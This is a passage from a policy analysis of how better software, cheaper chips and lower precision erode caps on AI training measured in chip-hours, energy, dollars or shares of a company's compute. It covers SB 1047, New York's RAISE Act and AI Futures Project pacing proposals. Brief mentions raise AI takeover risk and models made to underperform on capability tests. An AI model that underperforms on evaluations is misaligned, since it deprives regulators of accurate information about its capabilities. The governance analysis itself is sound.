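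Some kernels also save energy directly, by moving less data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that, in a modern chip, one 16-bit operation uses roughly 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from main memory uses roughly 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as more than 500 operations. A kernel like FlashAttention could save more energy than its effect on utilization suggests, but Enskat and Wiesner switched such kernels off in their tests, so their results do not measure this saving.

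An energy cap even rewards running chips more slowly, which would be wasteful under a chip-hour cap. A chip with a slower clock can work at a lower voltage, and the energy needed to charge its wires rises with the square of the voltage. A 10% cut in voltage would save about 19% of that energy. A developer with plenty of chips and time could therefore slow its chips and fit more operations into the same number of megawatt-hours.

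Lower precision erodes an energy cap at least as easily as a chip-hour cap. An H100 does twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16 within the same 700-watt limit. If utilization and power draw stay the same, switching the base case to FP8 doubles the permitted run to 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Moving shorter numbers also takes less energy.

### Cooling and the electricity meter

A data centre uses electricity for more than its chips. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power draw divided by the draw of its computing equipment. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) cites a world average PUE of 1.56. Most of the excess goes to cooling, which can take up to 40% of a data centre's power.

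If the cap applies to the whole facility's energy use, better cooling allows a larger training run. A developer who lowered the PUE from the average of 1.56 to 1.1 would have 42% more energy for computing, without changing the chips or software. The most a developer could gain over the average is 56%, in a facility with no overhead. A cap on the energy used by the computing equipment alone would exclude this gain.

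But the facility's total is easier to check. An inspector can read it from the meter at the grid connection, or estimate it from the fuel burned by on-site generators, without seeing any code. To measure the computing equipment separately, the inspector needs instruments inside the building or has to trust the equipment's own readings. According to Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues, NVIDIA's monitoring software can be off by 5% in either direction, and readings from the GPUs alone leave out the energy used by the ordinary processors that prepare the data. Either kind of meter would also count the electricity that a shared data centre uses to run finished models.

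A regulator also cannot infer operations from energy use with much confidence. In experiments with ECOpt, a program for tuning models, Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues found that operation counts can be uncorrelated with energy use. Their experiments mostly involved running image classifiers, and large language models are more uniform, but two training runs that use the same energy can still differ considerably in their number of operations.

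### Better chips and the physical limit

Over several years, new chips erode an energy cap more than better software does. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that operations per joule on leading chips had doubled about every two years. At 40% a year, a fixed amount of energy would allow a run 5.4 times as large after five years and 29 times as large after ten.

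Even so, developers have used far more electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year, and that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. The number of training operations has grown faster, by about fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. So if a power cap had held frontier developers to a constant number of megawatts, their runs could still have grown in operations, though much more slowly.

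Ho and colleagues estimated the physical limit on operations per joule for chips made with present-day methods. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Each switch needs a minimum energy to store a bit reliably, which they put between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, and one operation on 4-bit floating-point (FP4) numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. The energy for the wires depends on their length and the voltage. The researchers drew values at random from the plausible range for each quantity, and the results centred on 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction.

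Ho and colleagues compare this limit with the H100's peak of 1.4 × 10^12 FP16 operations per joule. Because they expect the energy of an operation to grow with the square of the number of bits, they divide their limit by 16 to convert it to FP16, and find room for about a 200-fold improvement. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the limit about 16 years after the H100's 2022 release.

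For a cap on training, the 200-fold figure is too low, because an energy cap doesn't restrict precision and a developer could also gain the factor of 16 from lower precision. At the estimated limit, the base case's 1,296 megawatt-hours would be enough for 2.2 × 10^28 FP4 operations, about 7,000 times the original run and more than any operation cap in current proposals would allow. The limit would not apply to radically different hardware, such as reversible circuits that recover most of the energy they use.

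### Existing limits on data-centre power

Several governments limit how much power data centres can use, though mainly to protect land and electricity supplies. Since 2022, the Netherlands has barred new data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and need at least 70 megawatts, except in two places. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, then began to ration capacity in megawatts. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators and required them to keep their PUE at or below 1.3. A 2025 Texas law can force new users of 75 megawatts or more to reduce their draw during grid emergencies.

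None of these rules distinguishes training from running a finished model, or AI from video streaming. They would also be loose caps on training. An H100 uses about one kilowatt, including its share of server power and cooling, so a 70-megawatt facility could hold 70,000 of them. At 40% utilization, that is enough for 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres to slow the AI industry down until democratic institutions could catch up. Existing data centres could still train models under a moratorium, and they would support larger runs every year as their owners replaced old chips with more efficient ones.

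### Operations per dollar

For rented chips, the number of operations that a dollar buys is

3,600 × H × U / p

where p is the price of a chip for one hour. An H100 at 40% utilization in BF16 does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so at $2 an hour a dollar buys 7.1 × 10^17. A budget of $100 million then buys 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 60% utilization in FP8, the same budget buys 2.1 × 10^26, three times as much. If the price stays the same, a spending cap erodes through software exactly as a chip-hour cap does.

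The price of renting an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. At 40% utilization in BF16, $100 million would have bought 2.2 × 10^25 operations at the first price and 5.0 × 10^25 at the second. The largest run allowed under a fixed spending cap would therefore have more than doubled in a little over two years, with the same chip and the same software.

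In other months, rising rental prices would have tightened a spending cap. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which would have cut the largest permitted training run by 28%. In September 2026, the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gave a price of $3.28, up from $2.69 a month earlier.

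The same report put the B200 at $6.75 an hour, about twice the price of an H100. Its BF16 peak is about 2.3 times as high, so switching to it would have bought only about 10% more BF16 operations per dollar. The table compares three caps, each set just high enough to allow the base case, and gives the largest run each permits after each change, in units of 10^24 FLOP. The spending cap uses these September prices. The energy figures assume the H100 power draw described earlier, the same draw for FP8, and a B200 that uses the same share of its 1,000-watt limit as the H100 does of its own.

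| Cap | 60% utilization | FP8 | B200s in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.16 million AI chip-hours | 4.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 1,296 megawatt-hours | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| $7.1 million in chip rental | 4.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

New chips do little to erode the spending cap here because their owners charge for the extra speed, but that reflects one month in a tight market. Over a longer period, Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in new AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, took over the market. The 49% figure is adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment it is 45%, so a spending cap that rose with inflation would erode slightly faster than one fixed in dollars.

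The price of electricity sets a very low floor under the cost of computing. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for 1.7 × 10^23 operations at the physical limit estimated by Ho and colleagues. That is over 200,000 times what a dollar bought in the $2 example, so the floor won't help a regulator for a long time.

### California's double test

California's SB 1047 combined a spending test with an operation test. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing when training began. The thresholds were a trigger rather than a cap, since developers who crossed them would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down.

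A model had to meet both tests, so the law's effective threshold was the higher of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million could buy. The two are equal when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. At $2 an hour, an H100 reaches that point by performing 5.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which is 56% of its BF16 peak or 28% of its FP8 peak. Below that speed, 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, so the operations test set the threshold. Above it, the cost test set the threshold, and every further gain in efficiency raised the minimum size of run that the law covered.

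The table shows this for two levels of efficiency and two prices. The last column gives the threshold for a law that covers any model meeting either test.

| H100 running at | Price per hour | $100 million buys | Threshold if both tests apply | Threshold if either applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, BF16 | $2.00 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 40%, BF16 | $3.53 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
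| 60%, FP8 | $2.00 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 60%, FP8 | $3.53 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

Under the both-tests rule, a developer in the third row could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the law's threshold, and have no duties. An either-test rule would still erode as efficiency improved, but it would never let a developer use more than 10^26 operations without duties.

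If operations per dollar had grown by 49% a year from the $2 base case, $100 million would have bought 10^26 operations after about 10 months and 5.2 × 10^26 after five years. Regulators could not have corrected this, because the $100 million figure was in the statute and could change only with inflation. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation threshold, but lowering it would have had no effect on a model that cost $99 million.

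The cost test was meant to reassure startups and universities that the law would never apply to them, and a fixed sum is easier to understand than a number of operations. The test also left the bill open to the objection in Newsom's veto message that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Efficiency gains would have made that objection stronger every year.

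### New York's RAISE Act and research spending

New York's RAISE Act originally had the same double test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model by both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It also covered models that a developer distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million would have bought 3.6 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilization in BF16 and 1.1 × 10^25 at 60% in FP8.

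Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. The amended act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A faster kernel does not change a run's nominal operations or, at least directly, a company's revenue, so the amendments removed the part of the law that systems efficiency would have eroded.

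Other proposals would base regulation on a company's research spending instead of the cost of one model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that regulation should apply to the large companies at the frontier because many of the risks come from how a company works and not from the properties of a single model. They suggested spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. In its 2025 proposal for a transparency law, Anthropic suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

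Systems efficiency has less effect on who meets a company spending threshold like this. When a large developer's chips become twice as productive, it can halve the cost of a given run and fall below a per-model threshold, but it will probably spend the savings on more research, which keeps it above a company threshold. A small company with excellent engineers could still train a powerful model for far less than $1 billion. A company threshold also works only as a trigger, because if a government capped spending at $1 billion a year, the permitted amount of training would grow with every improvement in operations per dollar.

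### What counts as spending

Erben and colleagues concluded that cost thresholds would be feasible for the European Union but would offer little advantage over counting operations. One objection is that regulators would have to adjust the threshold for falling hardware prices as well as for better algorithms. Another is that there is no standard way to measure the cost of training. They equate the AI Act's 10^25 operations with about $7 million. With H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization, that many operations would cost about $14 million in BF16 and almost exactly $7 million in FP8.

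A spending cap has to define which costs count. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries. Under a cap that counted only the final run, a company could spend many times the limit on experiments, including work to make the final run more efficient.

A spending cap also has to specify whose price applies. SB 1047 used average market prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them, but developers have many prices to choose from. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Under the same cap, a developer who used the first figure could do a 29% larger training run than one who used the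 second. IntuitionLabs found that in September the largest cloud companies offered GPUs for $6.88 to $14.24 an hour, and smaller ones for $1.99 to $6.79.

A regulator could name an official index instead. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that combines prices from across the rental market into a single hourly figure for the H100, A100 and B200. Such an index removes the developer's discretion, but the size of the permitted run then depends on the day training starts. The 22% rise in H100 prices that 정 reported between early August and early September 2026 would have shrunk the permitted run by 18%.

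The largest companies would benefit most from a cap based on what developers actually paid, because they own their chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, uses a price of about $30,000 for an H100. Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity to run one for five years costs about $3,000. Spread over five years of constant use, the chip and its electricity together cost about 75 cents an hour. At that rate, $100 million would buy 1.9 × 10^26 operations in BF16 at 40% utilization, compared with 7.1 × 10^25 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

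The 75 cents leaves out the cooling and power equipment, fast networks, maintenance and specialized staff that *GATE* lists among the extra costs of large clusters. It also assumes that the chip stays useful for five years. If the owner writes it off over three years instead, the cost rises to about $1.21 an hour, so a developer could enlarge its permitted run by choosing a longer period. 정 notes that the investor Michael Burry has already accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last longer than they do.

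Companies that design their own chips would have a further advantage. Google and Amazon buy theirs from manufacturing partners at close to the cost of production, while NVIDIA's customers pay NVIDIA's much higher margin. By Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025, a dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar another company spent on NVIDIA's GB300. Epoch warns that this comparison favors Google's chips, since an outside buyer would have to pay more for them. But under a cap on actual spending, Google's lower cost is what would count, so Google could do a larger training run than its competitors. A regulator could prevent this by applying market prices to every company, but would have to estimate the price of chips that their owner rarely sells.

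### Whether efficiency raises the price of chips

A chip-hour that does more work is worth more to whoever rents it. If only one developer finds a better kernel, chip prices stay the same and that developer keeps the whole gain. But if everyone adopts the kernel, renters may bid prices up, so a dollar buys fewer operations than it would from the speedup alone.

Suppose the supply of chips is fixed and every chip becomes e times as productive. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in the operations buyers want when the price of an operation falls by one per cent. When the market clears, a dollar buys e^(1/ε) times as many operations as before, and the rent of a chip is e^(1 − 1/ε) times as high. If chips become twice as productive and ε is 2, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations instead of twice as many, and renting a chip costs 1.4 times as much. If ε is 1, rents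 don't change and the spending cap erodes by the full factor of two. If ε is less than 1, rents fall and the cap erodes faster than the software improves.

The market in 2026 looks more like the first case. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report on NVIDIA's earnings call of 17 November, says customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the H100's generation, at up to twice the original price. Meanwhile, the price users paid per unit of AI output was falling. This pattern would arise if chips did more work per hour and customers wanted much more of that work as it got cheaper.

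Other causes would also raise rents. The September report attributes the rise in H100 rents to a shortage of newer chips, and demand for AI would probably have grown without any improvement in software. Manufacturers respond to high rents by making more chips, but *GATE* assumes that the cost of expanding computing capacity rises steeply with speed, because chip factories take about two years to build. Higher rents may therefore slow the erosion of a spending cap for a few years, until new factories open.

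## Caps on one run, on a period and on a share of a company's computing

Every cap has a scope as well as a unit. The scope is the set of computations that a regulator adds up and compares with the limit. It may be one training run, everything a developer computes in a year, or one kind of work as a share of all the developer's computing. A faster kernel can affect two caps in the same unit differently if their scopes differ.

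The main prohibitions in the treaty proposals, such as the 10^24 FLOP limit in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, apply to single runs. That fits the idea that training compute is a proxy for the risk a given system poses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says courts and regulators might rely on this proxy even under existing law. But a limit on each run doesn't limit the number of runs.

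### One fleet under three rules

Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s, runs them in BF16 all year and wants to use all of them for research. At 40% utilization the chips do 1.25 × 10^25 operations in the year. Better kernels then raise utilization to 60% and the total to 1.87 × 10^25.

If the law limits each run to 10^24 FLOP, the company can complete 12 full-sized runs a year at 40% utilization and 18 at 60%. It could instead do about 1,250 experiments of 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilization and about 1,870 at 60%. The largest permitted run is unchanged, so the cap has not eroded, but the company can do 50% more research.

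Suppose the law instead gives the company a research budget of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP a year. At 60% utilization, the company uses up the budget by the end of August, and its chips have to do other work, such as serving customers, for the rest of the year. The number of experiments stays at 1,250. The budget cancels the efficiency gain only if it is tight. With a budget of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would keep the whole gain, because it would stay under the limit even at 60%.

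A third rule might let the company use 15% of its chip-hours for research, the equivalent of 150 chips. Those chips do 1.9 × 10^24 operations a year at 40% utilization and 2.8 × 10^24 at 60%, so the computing done for research grows by half while its share of chip-hours stays at 15%.

| Rule | Research operations a year, at 40% and 60% | Largest possible run within the year, at 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
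| 10^24 FLOP per run | 1.25 × 10^25; 1.87 × 10^25 | 10^24; 10^24 |
| 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP per year | 1.25 × 10^25; 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25; 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 15% of chip-hours | 1.9 × 10^24; 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24; 2.8 × 10^24 |

Only the yearly operation budget keeps both columns fixed, but it also lets the company use the whole budget on one very large run. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) recommends combining scopes for this kind of reason, with a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax below that cap, and a limit on individual runs as a backstop against evasion. The cap on total compute would limit the gains from better kernels if it were measured in operations, but not if it were measured in chip-hours.

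Training compute is harder to count under a yearly budget than under a per-run cap, because the yearly total includes thousands of small experiments. A regulator who limits single runs can ignore every job far below the limit, but has to decide where one run ends. If a developer could train to the limit, stop, and start a "new" run from the same weights, the cap would restrict nothing, so the rule has to add up all the training behind a given set of weights.

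### The August proposal

Limits on shares of a company's compute come mainly from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In August 2026 it published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of options for slowing, or "pacing", American AI companies. It suggests starting with a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on outside customers. Companies would then resume some research, but they would have to either reserve minimum shares of compute for other work or use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

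The minimum shares are 70% of compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and results of the safety work, with some exceptions. A company that did capabilities research under the safety share would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors.

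For its projection, the group assumed that the minimums begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, and that the safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective research share 10%. The results depend on the group's own model of AI progress and on its members' median guesses for the parameters.

Lifland and colleagues expect human-driven improvements in inference efficiency to continue. They also want the government to measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the shares in response. If better kernels sped up research, regulators would see models improving faster than planned and could cut the share, even if they didn't know kernels were the cause. But the correction would come late, and companies might make their models underperform on the tests.

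Another weakness, which the essay acknowledges, is that a fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. In the essay's view, extra time is most valuable later, when progress is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions how much regulators gain by taking compute from capabilities research. In his economic model, a regulator limits both the services customers lose and the delay to any new capability. If a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. This result applies to his baseline budget, and the limit on delay restricts how much a slowdown can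 reduce the risk.

### The November proposal and its 15% cap

In November the group focused on measurement. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips requires knowing how a company uses all of its chips. Otherwise the company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

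A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) set out how the disclosures would work. A company would log every job on its chips, including the chip type, chip-hours and details of the work. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. In the example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute, and customer traffic that feeds back into training takes another 2%. Serving other customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle.

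On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing these figures every two weeks, along with an estimate of their error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capabilities research. An independent auditor would check them. Once the disclosures worked, companies or the government could move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety work.

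Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (rapidly accelerating progress as AI takes over AI research) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable regime. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

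The estimate assumes that companies obey the cap, but a cap would give them a strong reason to cheat. They could rent outside chips or label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen consider the basic disclosures too weak given that incentive, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's whole fleet, a company under a nominal 15% cap could use as much as 21%. This would allow 40% more research, nearly as much as raising utilization from 40% to 60%.

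Other groups have proposed similar shifts. IFP, an American think tank, would first define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models and developing applications.

### What the share measures

The November proposal measures the share in "quality-adjusted GPU-hours", which a company could state in H100-equivalents, with published conversion ratios. Like a cap on H100-equivalent-hours, this measure adjusts for faster chips but not for better software. The proposed logs have no entry for utilization or operations. The measure would account for better software only if companies revised the ratios as their software improved and used different ratios for different kinds of work.

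Better reliability is partly an exception. Larsen and Dean count downtime as idle compute, so if a company prevents crashes in its research cluster, the recovered hours count as research.

Measuring the share in operations would not solve the problem. If better kernels speed up all of a company's work equally, research remains 15% of total operations and still grows by half. The unit matters only when efficiency changes unevenly. Suppose the 1,000-chip company raises utilization from 40% to 60% in research alone. Under a cap of 15% of operations, it would have to cut research from 150 chips to 105, and research operations would grow by only 5%. If it instead improved only the software that serves customers, it could expand research to 209 chips and increase research operations by 40%.

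A minimum share of computing for customers works differently from a maximum share for research. When a company serves the same customers with fewer chips, it must find more customers to stay above a 70% minimum or, failing that, shut chips down or cut other work. Under a 15% maximum for research, it can leave the spare chips idle and continue its research.

Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capabilities research seems to cover work on kernels that speed up training. The 15% cap would then restrict the compute for this work, but would probably not slow it much, because developing a kernel often takes very little compute. A faster program written to serve customers may also help research, because companies run the same kinds of models internally.

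The amount of computing in the research share also grows with the fleet. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a company's fleet grew that fast, then after about 15 months 15% of it would provide as much computing as the 66% that capabilities work took before the cap. With the rise in utilization from 40% to 60%, this would take about 11 months.

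The one-year delay is still meaningful, because the estimate compares a world with the cap to a world without it, and companies would buy chips and improve their software in both. The cap would still hold research to less than a quarter of what the same fleet could otherwise do. But it doesn't limit the total amount of research, and if the government lifted it, a company could raise its research compute from 15% to 66% of the fleet almost at once. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to an earlier AI Futures Project plan, under which countries would build up huge amounts of compute while holding back software research. It argues that if the deal broke down, that compute would make an intelligence explosion much faster.

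### Why the number of runs matters

Researchers find better training methods largely by trying ideas and keeping those that work. As Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, more compute lets them run more experiments in parallel. More efficient software does the same with the chips they already have. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the final training run takes only about 10% of research compute, so a limit on that run does little to slow the search for better methods. In the 1,000-chip example, a final run using 10% of the year's operations would take 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. A per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP would cut that run by a fifth, freeing 2% of the year's operations, which the company could use for experiments instead.

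Experiments do not speed up progress one for one, because somebody has to think of them and interpret the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour stays the same, getting 50% more operations from better kernels makes progress about 20% faster (1.5^0.45). Cutting the research share of computing from 66% to 15% would slow progress to about 51% of its former speed, and the better kernels would bring it back to 62%. But AI agents now do part of the labour, and they run on the same chips. If they did all of it, labour would rise and fall with compute, so the cut would slow progress to 23% of its former speed and the better kernels would bring it back to 34%.

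Some researchers worry that this effect could become self-sustaining. Forethought argued in 2025 that more efficient experiments and training runs could let AI progress keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI progress with compute and human labour held fixed, and such an acceleration occurs in 49% of its simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other parameters together. Efficiency here means research output per unit of compute, so it includes better algorithms as well as faster software.

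In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The number of runs matters here too, because developers have to find out by trial which tasks and scoring rules work. If each run used the full 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues allow for post-training, the 1,000 H100s could do 125 runs a year at 40% utilization and 187 at 60%. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* adds that developers may also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more computation when it runs. A cap on training does not count that computation, and faster software lets the same chips do more of it.

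Simply delaying a large run may therefore gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's modelling, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. During the delay, researchers accumulate improvements that the next run can use, which he calls a software overhang.

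Lifland was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In it, Amodei favours a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. He notes that companies have for years used AI to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips. A waiting period might delay the newest models' contribution to this work, if regulators counted it as improving future models, but it would not limit the number of experiments. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, rate caps on research compute as similar to such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

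### The case for limiting the largest run

Many small experiments may not replace one large run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at every scale from those that help disproportionately when developers have a lot of compute. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations in the second group. Under a low per-run cap, a developer with better kernels could test more such ideas but could not build the large model in which they help most.

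Evidence on capabilities also suggests that the size of individual runs matters. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studied models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope was the same in both families, although their algorithms differed. In the paper's theoretical model, slower growth in compute slows the growth of time horizons proportionally. If so, a per-run cap that stopped training runs from growing would have a large effect even if developers could repeat permitted runs as often as they liked.

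That relationship describes models of different sizes, trained with the methods of their time, so it doesn't measure how far better methods could improve a model under a fixed cap. Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that compute caps alone would not dramatically slow the search for such methods. A cap on operations per run therefore controls the size of a model's training firmly, but its capabilities less firmly. In Tadepalli's model with fixed labour, the rise in utilization from 40% to 60% would speed up software progress by about 20% under such a cap. The practical gain would be smaller if many of the resulting ideas worked only in runs above the cap.

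## Operation caps that are enforced through hardware

Enforcing a cap of 10^24 operations requires counting the operations in a run, but inspectors in a data centre cannot see them. They have to estimate the count from the number of chips, how long the chips run and how much power they draw. The estimate depends on assumptions about utilization and precision, both of which better software can change. If the software improves while the assumptions stay the same, a run can exceed the cap while the official count stays below it, so the operation cap erodes as a hardware cap would.

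### The 16-chip limit

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP but lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on one job over a network. Nobody counts operations on these small clusters. The draft instead relies on them being too slow to reach 10^24 FLOP in a practical time.

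Scher and colleagues assume training in FP8 at 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second and take two years to reach 10^24 operations. The table shows how the time changes with precision and utilization, for that ban and for two lower thresholds in the draft.

| Training on 16 H100-equivalents | To 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts | To 10^23 FLOP, the post-training ban | To 10^24 FLOP, the main ban |
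|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 40% | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| FP8 at 50% | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| FP4 at 50% | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |

The last row covers chips whose FP4 rate is four times their FP16 rate. The B200 is one of these, and under the draft's rating seven B200s count as just under 16 H100-equivalents. The limit therefore gives a margin of five years against a developer who trains in BF16 at ordinary utilization, but only one year against one who makes good use of FP4.

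One year is probably too pessimistic for now, because FP4 speeds up whole runs by much less than it increases peak rates. If a developer matched the best published utilization, 55%, and FP4 made training 1.6 to 2.1 times as fast, the cluster would need about 1.7 to 2.3 years, close to the draft's estimate. There is also a limit to how much software can shorten the time, since the cluster would take six months even at full utilization in FP4, which no real run reaches.

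Chips with unusually fast FP4 circuits could further shorten the time the permitted cluster needs, depending on how inspectors rate them. A GB300 works six times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. At 50% utilization, the cluster would still need a year if inspectors rated the chip by its FP4 speed, but eight months if they rated it by its 16-bit speed. The draft's definition allows either rating.

The two-year margin also applies only to new models. For models that existed before the agreement, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, and under the draft's assumptions an unmonitored cluster could reach that limit in 73 days.

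To restore a two-year margin against FP4 at 50%, the parties could halve the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which the draft mentions as a possible revision. But smaller clusters are harder to find, and MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Better algorithms would also require a lower limit. At the threefold yearly gain the draft cites, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years, unless the draft's research bans stopped that progress.

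### Efficient chips and concealment

Scher and colleagues write that a data centre with more efficient chips would be easier to conceal, because it would use less electricity for the same or better performance. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the lowest power draw at which satellites can reliably find a site. B200s with the same BF16 capacity would draw only about 6 megawatts, assuming cooling and other overhead scale with the chips' power limits. If operations per joule kept improving by 40% a year, the same capacity would need less than 2 megawatts after five years.

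Better software, like better chips, means that inspectors have to find smaller facilities to enforce an operation cap, though the draft discusses this effect only for chips. Raising utilization from 40% to 60% lets about 6,700 H100s do the work of 10,000, and switching to FP8 lets 5,000 do it. The cap still permits the same number of operations after such a gain.

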